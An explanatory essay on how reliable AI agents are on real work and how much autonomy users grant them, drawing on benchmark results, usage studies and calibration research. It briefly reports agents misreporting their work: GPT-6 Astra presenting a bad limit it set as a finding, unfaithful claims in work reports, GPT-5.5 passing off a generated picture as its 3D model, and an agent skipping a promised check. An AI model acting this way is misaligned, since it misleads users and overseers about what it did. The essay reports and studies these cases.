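The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each.

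When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score by mid-2026 was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so how often a user sees an agent fail depends heavily on which agent she has.

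Part of the rise up to mid-2026 probably came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it found nothing more to correct or the budget ran out.

Even the best agent therefore falls short of a professional on 59% of these projects. Agents do no better on the everyday work of a research group. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, and then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing.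 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested the two models in its title and four others, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

People who use agents see fewer failures than these tests suggest. They choose the tasks, they can correct the agent as it works, and they may accept less than a finished professional product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When users seemed to know at least a moderate amount about their task, they succeeded at least partly in 91–92% of sessions. The premise that agents fail often is true of demanding projects an agent has to finish alone, but much less true of the work people usually give it.

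It is also becoming less true. Suppose a client tried an agent on freelance projects in October 2025, saw it fail at nearly everything and concluded that it succeeds 2.5% of the time. She was right then, but if she still believes that, she now underrates Fable 5.2 by almost 39 percentage points. Her outdated belief makes no difference if she would delegate only at a success rate of at least 88%. But if her threshold is 25%, like that of the programmer who could easily catch every failure, she is keeping work that she should delegate.

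Even experts' beliefs about AI capabilities can become outdated within weeks. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon so far was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the estimate was very uncertain (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

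Benchmarks are also becoming less useful for correcting such beliefs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The title of its November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

### Failures that people miss

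People notice some failures immediately, such as a program that crashes or a chart with no labels, but they miss many others. In one random sample, more than a third of the agents' work reports contained an unfaithful claim, and programmers in the Python experiment fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults.

The Remote Labor Index includes an example from outside programming. One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a client would have discovered only by opening the model.

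The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the judge's standard so that earlier models would score roughly 3%, about the same as people had given them. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted were ones people had rejected. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and people passed 8.33%.

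The center attributes these errors to the judge's difficulty in operating professional software. A person who only glances at the result has a similar problem, because she sees the picture but not the model behind it. The judge made its large errors on newer AI models, which suggests that superficial checks miss more failures as agents improve, though nobody has shown this for human clients.

### How much autonomy users grant

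Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of how much freedom people give agents in their own work. The researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. They could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but on the API they could see only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message.

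| Measure | Starting point | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | about 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns | under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Tool calls with human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (most complex tasks) |

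The auto-approve setting lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or the user stops it. "Longest" refers to the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed.

In the API data, people supervised complex tasks less closely than simple ones, even though an agent has more opportunities to go wrong on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. On either explanation, people are not simply matching their supervision to the risk of failure.

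The comparison has some weaknesses. Claude rated each tool call for complexity and human involvement, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so both percentages are probably too high. A company might also review an agent's work later, and Anthropic can't see that review.

The growth of the longest turns is harder to interpret. If autonomy depended only on what models can do, Anthropic's researchers would have expected jumps at each new release, but the growth was smooth. They therefore think that users were gradually building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. Autonomy could still have followed reliability with a delay. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people moved their beliefs only about half as far as the evidence warranted. If users of a better model learn just as slowly, a sudden improvement in reliability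 will produce a gradual increase in autonomy. The researchers also averaged over seven days, which smooths out short jumps.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which could have happened without users losing trust in the agent. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may also have moved from hobby projects over the holidays to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

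Data from Anthropic's own staff fit better with the argument that failures limit autonomy. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But staff may have intervened less because they had stopped paying attention, and Claude again judged whether a task had succeeded.

### Trust or better supervision

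A user who switches on auto-approve may trust the agent because she has grown used to it, whether or not it deserves her trust. Or she may have found that watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong is a better way to supervise the agent than confirming fifty harmless commands.

Anthropic favours the second reading because experienced users both auto-approve more and interrupt more, and a person who had stopped watching would have little reason to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

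A rough calculation shows how much the switch to auto-approve would have to explain. Suppose that users interrupt a share a of turns with auto-approve on and a share m with it off, and that auto-approve covers 20% of a new user's turns and 40% of an experienced user's. If the setting accounts for the whole rise in interruptions, then

0.2a + 0.8m = 5% and 0.4a + 0.6m = 9%,

which gives a = 21% and m = 1%. Users would have to interrupt 21 times as often when they auto-approve. That seems a lot, although people who approve each step can also stop the agent by refusing permission. Experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons too, such as giving the agent harder tasks, which Anthropic acknowledges. Measuring interruptions separately for the two settings would settle how much the setting matters.

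Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. In about 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed what they wanted. A higher interruption rate shows that users are involved, but doesn't show that they are stopping more mistakes.

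Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Those who disliked the agent would have stopped long before that. Someone who uses an agent so heavily may have been ready to auto-approve in the first week. Because Claude Code asks for permission by default, some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked.

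To tell trust from better supervision, researchers would need to know how many of the agent's mistakes each group let through. They could insert harmless errors into some sessions and compare the share that users catch when they approve every step and when they only watch. If users catch as many by watching, auto-approve saves effort without reducing safety. The earlier finding that many developers approve actions without a close look suggests that users who approve every step may catch few errors, which would make it easier for users who only watch to do as well.

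People can also limit the damage an agent could do without limiting how long it works alone. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, for example by making a capable agent consult its user before every action or letting a weaker one work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. On the API, 80% of tool calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. A user can reasonably grant more autonomy to an agent whose actions are easy to undo, even if it fails as often as other agents.

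### Do people grant too little autonomy?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, people rely on agents too little. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar claims. All three companies would profit if people used more AI, but their claims may still be correct.

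The claim draws partly on METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code, by contrast, lasted about 42 minutes at the time of the study. Anthropic itself says these figures are not directly comparable.

One is that 50% success is not reliability. At 80% success, Opus 4.5's time horizon is only 27 minutes, as METR notes in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. METR estimates the horizons by fitting a curve that relates the probability of success p to the time t that the task takes a human:

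p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the 50% time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls on longer tasks. For Opus 4.5, h is 289 minutes, and the 80% horizon implies that k is about 0.58. The programmer who needed an 88% chance of success before she would accept work unchecked should therefore delegate only tasks that would take a human up to about ten minutes. If she could cheaply catch every failure, her threshold would be 25%, and she should delegate the five-hour tasks too.

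The ten-minute figure is very rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Within that range, the time a human needs for a task does little to predict whether an agent will succeed. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for agents than shorter ones. The agents could not transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours. A user who decides by length alone would often delegate the wrong tasks.

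The other difference is that METR measures how long a human would need, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn does seven hours of human work, and users who allow such turns would already be granting more than METR's 50% horizon. If the agent spends most of the turn waiting for slow tests, they would be granting far less. We can't tell from the two numbers whether there is an overhang without knowing what the agent did during those turns.

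Usage data are limited as evidence of underreliance because Anthropic sees the tasks that people give to Claude but not the ones they keep for themselves. Studying more sessions would not remove this selection effect. To detect underreliance, researchers have to collect tasks that people did themselves and find out how well an agent would have done them.

Epoch AI's test comes close to this, since its staff normally do the work. None of the models met the standard, so Epoch was right not to accept their output unchecked. Letting an agent write a draft could still have been worthwhile if correcting it took less time than starting from scratch, but Hong and colleagues did not measure this. They removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is the clearest case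 of people giving an agent more autonomy because it was reliable, but unlike most users, Epoch's staff evaluate AI for a living and had graded the work against written criteria.

People may also be right to keep much of their freelance work, since even Fable 5.2 matches the professional on fewer than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such benchmarks consist of well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even high scores would not mean that an agent could do the whole job. Some people must be underrelying on agents, if only because scores have risen so fast since they last tried one, but nobody has measured how many do so or how much they lose by it.

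### Expertise, success and giving up

Anthropic's later study of expertise shows that how much an agent does on its own depends on the user as well as the agent. The study covers about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as done, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users kept control of execution and about 16 when they left most of the planning to it.

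Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating reflected expertise in the specific task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per instruction | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
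| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions that ended in at least partial success | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions that users abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Verified success required both Claude's judgement that the user had achieved the goal and hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code. The researchers compared success rates among sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value, month and broad type of user. People in other occupations did almost as well as software professionals when they produced code, so understanding the task seems to matter more than being able to program.

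Experts seem to grant more autonomy partly because they do different work. Each step up in expertise went with 9% more actions per instruction, after accounting for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴), compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

The results fit the idea that people grant autonomy when it works for them. Experts give precise instructions and notice when the agent is making a mistake, so the same agent is more reliable for them and they can let it do more at a time. Novices have more failures and give up more quickly, so failure seems to limit the autonomy they grant.

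Whether novices give up too soon is unclear. Of their troubled sessions, 60% end in at least partial success, so continuing often works. But the sessions they abandon are probably the ones that were going worst, and a novice who can't tell what went wrong may be right to stop before accepting broken work.

Some of the link between expertise and success may also come from how the researchers measured them. When Claude rated users' expertise, it considered what they had asked it to verify. Someone who asks for tests will therefore look more expert and is also more likely to end up with passing tests, which count as evidence of success. Partial success requires no such evidence, and the relative gap between novices and others is much smaller on that measure. The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone went on to use the code.

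### Fewer failures, more unnoticed errors

If people grant autonomy according to the failures they notice, an improvement in the agent can increase the number of errors that get through. Suppose an agent takes N actions, fails on a share f of them, and its user catches a share d of the failures. The number of uncaught errors is

N × f × (1 − d).

The table compares an unreliable agent under close supervision with a much better one that its user hardly checks. The numbers are invented.

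| | Unreliable agent | Better agent | Better agent with three times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of failures caught | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Failures caught | 90 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Errors left uncaught | 10 | 9.5 | 28.5 |

The better agent fails a tenth as often but leaves almost as many uncaught errors. With the old agent, the user caught a failure about once every 11 actions, and now she catches one every 2,000. The agent looks nearly perfect to her, so it is natural for her to give it more work. If she triples the work, uncaught errors also triple.

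A catch rate of 5% is extreme. If she still caught 39% of the failures, as the programmers did with hidden faults in the Python experiment, she would miss about 18 in the better agent's 3,000 actions. To keep that number at ten, she would have to catch two thirds of the failures. Her catch rate could fall because she checks less, or because the mistakes a better agent still makes are subtle.

Giving the better agent more work may still be the right decision for her. She gets three times as much done with slightly fewer uncaught errors per action, and she no longer has to correct 90 failures. If the value of the finished work outweighs the harm those errors do her, she gains by tripling it. But her customers may not gain if the errors expose their data or cause them to be charged the wrong amount.

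The argument that failures limit autonomy is therefore strongest for failures that are frequent, obvious and harmful to the person who delegates. Epoch did not delegate the tasks that agents visibly did badly, and novices abandoned sessions that were going wrong. An error that the user never sees gives her no reason to reduce the agent's autonomy, however much it harms someone else.

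## Ways to bring belief closer to performance

A user who never sees an agent's errors must learn about them another way. She could consult measurements of the agent, get a better estimate of its chance of success, use an interface that makes her check its work more closely, or keep her own records. Researchers have mostly tested whether such information is accurate, and have seldom tested whether it helps people delegate better.

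### Measured track records

Rabanser and colleagues measured the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks five times each to see whether the agent behaved the same way every time.

Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund, and an agent that receives the same request five times approves it three times and refuses it twice. Its success rate is 0.6, so by the formula from the first section its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. An agent that always approves the refund scores 1, and so does one that always refuses it, because the formula measures repeatability, not correctness. Consistency matters to a user because the more consistent an agent is, the better she can predict from one trial how it will handle the same request again.

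Five runs give only a rough measurement. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes split four to one or five to zero.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure how much an agent's resource use varies between runs. A data-analysis agent might use 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same task, so a user could correctly predict whether it would succeed and still be wrong about the cost.

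They measure predictability by the calibration and discrimination of the agent's stated confidence. In their example, a team uses an agent to review code and automatically blocks a change when the agent is more than 85% confident that it has found a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it states 90% confidence, the rule will block many sound changes. The team could adjust the stated confidence to match the agent's accuracy on average. But if the adjusted confidence is about 70% for every claim, no cut-off will separate real bugs from false alarms.

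Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. Calibration got noticeably better. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Users therefore can't assume that a new model with a higher benchmark score will behave more predictably.

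Nobody in this study had to decide whether to delegate. Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether users perceive reliability accurately, and whether showing them measured estimates would help more than showing them the agent's own confidence. The programmer also can't use a measurement made on airline requests to judge how often an agent can fix her online shop.

### Corrected confidence

Agents tend to overstate their chance of success, but other signs in a run may give a better estimate. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes. They summarised them in 48 features, such as the model's confidence in its first and last steps, how much that confidence varied within a step, and how it changed from one step to the next. A simple statistical model then learned from past runs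 which features were associated with success.

The table compares the agents' stated confidence with the corrected estimates. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and actual success rate across groups of attempts with similar confidence.

| Test | Calibration gap, stated | Calibration gap, corrected | Pairs ranked correctly, stated | Pairs ranked correctly, corrected |
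|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 12 points | 7 points | 66% | 75% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 45 points | 10 points | 59% | 71% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 66 points | 3 points | 61% | 64% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the correction nearly closed the calibration gap but hardly improved the ranking. The statistical model probably learned mainly that the agent usually failed there.

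An agent can also rank tasks correctly while overestimating its chances on all of them, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose an agent gives a 95% chance of success to tasks that it completes 60% of the time, and 90% to tasks that it completes 20% of the time. A programmer who delegates any task scored at 88% or higher would hand over both kinds, though the agent completes neither nearly that often. If she kept a record of the results, she could read "95%" as 60% and "90%" as 20%, and the ranking would become useful to her.

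Zhang and colleagues trained their method on a multiple-choice exam and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. It ranked pairs as well as a version trained on Humanity's Last Exam itself (64.5% against 64.4%), but its calibration gap was 50 points instead of 3. They attribute the larger gap to the difference between multiple-choice and open-ended reasoning. When they trained the method on seven sets of questions together and tested it on general-assistant tasks that were not in the training data, the calibration gap was 12 points, slightly smaller than after training on those tasks directly.

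Mammen and colleagues report an even clearer example of good calibration without discrimination. For one small model writing Python, an estimate based on the model's word probabilities had a calibration gap of 0.2 points but ranked 52% of pairs correctly. The model succeeded 36% of the time, so a user could have done about as well by assigning every task a 36% chance of success. Estimates based on the model's internal activity ranked up to 78% of pairs correctly on the same tasks.

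Most people who use commercial agents could not apply either method. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* points out that most companies do not give customers access to their models' word probabilities or internal activity. The paper's method instead asks the agent for separate ratings of its confidence in its next action and its doubt that the request is complete. If the doubt is high, the agent asks the user a question. The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. Averaged over five models, the agents' score for asking at the right times was 73% higher than with a single confidence rating. A user may also find two ratings more useful than one, because she can complete a vague request, but if the task itself is hard she should check the result or do the work herself.

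A company could also train the agent to state better probabilities. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model attempt household tasks in a text-based simulation and state at every step its chance of completing the task. Training rewarded probabilities that were close to the outcome. The calibration gap fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, and the model completed about as many tasks as before.

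Much of this improvement came from the model becoming less confident overall. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. But it also became somewhat better at picking out successes. Of the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and 56% to 66% afterwards, depending on the version. The model had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It got no better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, except in the first few steps of attempts in a second simulation.

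### Hard tasks and bad runs

A method that seems to detect failing runs may only be recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a method that correctly ranked 94% of pairs of successful and failed runs in simulated telecom support and 80% in programming. It asks how high such scores would be if both runs in each pair came from the same model on the same task.

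Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, trained programs to predict failure from the text of a run's first 20 steps, using 3,492 runs in which seven models tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. When comparing a failed run with a successful one, the programs rated the failed run as more likely to fail about 62% of the time. A score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed to fix the same bug did so 92% of the time. Nearly all the pairs (99.66%) compared runs on different bugs, so knowing which bugs were hard was enough to rank most pairs correctly.

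When the pairs came from the same bug, the programs were right 60% to 61% of the time, while guessing based only on which model was stronger overall was right 72% of the time. Adding the programs' predictions to what was already known about the bug and the model brought no measurable improvement.

What the user should do next depends on why the model failed. If the bug is hard for every model, she should fix it herself. If the model is weak, she should try a stronger one, and if it failed by chance, she should run it again. In a separate set of repeated runs with two older models, the same model often solved a bug on one attempt and failed on another. A second attempt therefore had a real chance of success, but she could not use the failure predictors to decide when to make one.

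Shi and Assunção used only the text of each run, so word probabilities or internal activity might contain more information about how the run was going. But Zhang and colleagues and Mammen and colleagues got their scores largely by comparing different tasks, so their methods may also be partly detecting task difficulty. An estimate of difficulty can still help a user decide which results to check, though she might learn as much by asking whether agents have failed at similar tasks before.

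None of these methods has been shown to change how people delegate, and neither has the detector for unfaithful reports or the instruction to look for bugs. They all improve the information, but the studies did not test what users do with it.

### Explanations and questions that make people think

Explaining an AI's answer does not always help people decide whether to accept it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), as recounted by Felder and colleagues, found in experiments that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and not examine the reasoning.

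Other researchers have tried to make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. These participants relied less on wrong suggestions than people who saw only explanations. But they often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, so users might well switch such a feature off if they could.

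Ghosh and colleagues tested this idea on plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. For the programmer's bug, one such assumption might be that every discount applies before the shipping fee. Other participants had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

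The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental workload. Asking both kinds of question was no better than asking about assumptions alone. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would pick the less effective one.

This experiment provides some of the best evidence that a remedy can change decisions, because the researchers knew which plans were wrong and checked whether people accepted them. They also counted how often people rejected sound plans, since a question that only made people suspicious would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The effects may be modest, because although people who had answered questions about assumptions changed their rating of the plan's readiness more often than people who had answered none, the association was weak (0.12 on a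 scale from 0 to 1). Participants couldn't choose to write without AI, so the experiment tested whether they accepted finished work, not whether they would delegate it.

### Reviewing an agent's plan with Waypoint

Waypoint, a tool by Felder and colleagues, applies similar ideas to coding agents. It marks the assumptions in an agent's plan and shows the evidence for each one. It also lists the main decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, and gives tests for whether each part of the work is finished. The developer can reject an assumption or comment on a line before letting the agent start.

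Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. They used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 plans without further help.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
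| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Agreed requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Developers spent longer with Waypoint than with the ordinary mode and specified more of the requirements that mattered to the result. The agents also followed those requirements more often. One developer using the ordinary mode had the agent add a final step to its plan to check the finished work against every requirement, but the agent never carried it out.

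It is less clear whether the developers' beliefs became more accurate. They were more willing to let the agent proceed, and 15 of the 16 said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. All 32 implementations passed all the researchers' tests of the new features, as did 16 that agents produced without a plan, so the tests revealed no plan that developers should have refused. To find out whether Waypoint helps people refuse bad plans, researchers would have to include some, as Ghosh and colleagues did.

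One implementation under the ordinary mode passed all of those tests but was still incomplete, because it left out the planned changes to the web and mobile versions. The developers stated their readiness before any of the code was written or tested, and they never saw it.

### Keeping a log

A user can also measure an agent's performance on her own tasks. Before she delegates a task, she writes down the chance that the result will be correct and how many minutes of her own time the task will take. Afterwards she records what happened. She has to write the forecast first because, once she knows the result, she may wrongly remember having expected it.

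She can score her forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/n) Σ (f − o)²,

where n is the number of tasks, f is the forecast probability for a task, and o is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here are five invented entries from the programmer's log.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference | Minutes expected | Minutes spent |
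|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix rounding on receipts | 0.9 | success | 0.01 | 10 | 12 |
| Add a filter to the order list | 0.8 | success | 0.04 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct fees on returned orders | 0.9 | failure | 0.81 | 20 | 55 |
| Update the payment software | 0.6 | failure | 0.36 | 30 | 50 |
| Write tests for discount codes | 0.7 | success | 0.09 | 15 | 18 |

The squared differences add up to 1.31, so her Brier score is 0.262, slightly worse than if she had answered 50% every time. Her confident mistake about returned orders accounts for more than half of the total. She also expected the work to take 90 minutes, but it took 150. She misjudged the time mainly because she misjudged the agent's reliability, since the two failures took up 55 of the extra 60 minutes.

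She can't improve her expected score by exaggerating. If the agent's true chance of success is p and she writes f, her expected score on the task is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²,

which is lowest when f equals p. If p is 0.6, an honest forecast gives an expected score of 0.24 and a forecast of 0.9 gives 0.33. Hathidara used the same property to reward the agent for honest probabilities.

The score also rewards discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to correct work than to incorrect work. Suppose one code reviewer is 70% confident that each submission is correct, while another is 95% confident in the correct ones and 30% confident in the incorrect ones. If 70% of the submissions are correct, the first reviewer scores 0.21 and the second gets a better score of about 0.03, even though the first is perfectly calibrated.

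Five entries are far too few to draw conclusions from. The programmer's forecasts averaged 78%, and the agent succeeded on three of the five tasks, or 60%. If her forecasts had been exactly right, she would still have seen three or fewer successes about 30% of the time. The same gap over 50 tasks would almost certainly be real.

The log is also only as accurate as her checks. If she glances at a patch and misses a fault, she will record a success. She could review a random fifth of the patches thoroughly and correct old entries when faults come to light. She should also decide in advance whether "success" means that the tests pass or that she would keep the code. She can't tell from the log whether the agent saves her time, because it includes no tasks that she did by hand. To find out, she would have to toss a coin for some tasks and do those that came up tails herself.

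The evidence for keeping a log is mostly indirect. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues moved their beliefs only about half as far as they should have, and a log would let them calculate the change instead of estimating it. But the developers in METR's first trial wrote down forecasts and actual times, and still believed that AI had sped them up. A log may help little unless someone adds up the entries and compares them with work done without AI.

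An organisation can collect log entries faster than one person can. It could pool its employees' logs by kind of task and follow METR's advice to ask the same people the same questions again later. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to live use. The finding that other models' failures predict an agent's failures well is another reason to share records. However, Shi and Assunção had results for exactly the same bugs, and a company seldom has to fix the same bug twice, so its records of similar bugs would predict less.

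### When the model changes

Any record becomes outdated when a company updates the model behind the agent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an update can change an agent's reliability in ways that its accuracy doesn't show, and that even a small change to its instructions can alter its behaviour. They recommend measuring reliability again after each update.

Suppose the programmer has logged 100 tasks, of which the old agent completed 60. Its replacement has a true success rate of 85% and completes 17 of its first 20 tasks. If she adds these to the old record, her estimate is 77/120, or 64%. If she delegates only above 70%, she will keep work she should hand over. If she instead counts the old record as only ten tasks, her estimate is (6 + 17)/30, or 77%, and she delegates. But this estimate depends heavily on 20 results, so a lucky streak could also mislead her. If an update instead made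 the agent worse at her kind of work, using the full record would keep her delegating for too long.

Her notes on which tasks are hard may stay useful longer than her estimate of the success rate. In Shi and Assunção's data, the bugs that other models failed on were mostly the ones these seven failed on too, so tasks that the old agent found hard are probably still the riskiest to give to the new one. She would have to measure the probabilities again, and she may not have long to do it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.7 in April 2026, with Opus 4.6 in between. If she had started with Opus 4.5 and logged three tasks a week, she would have had about 60 by the time Opus 4.7 came out.
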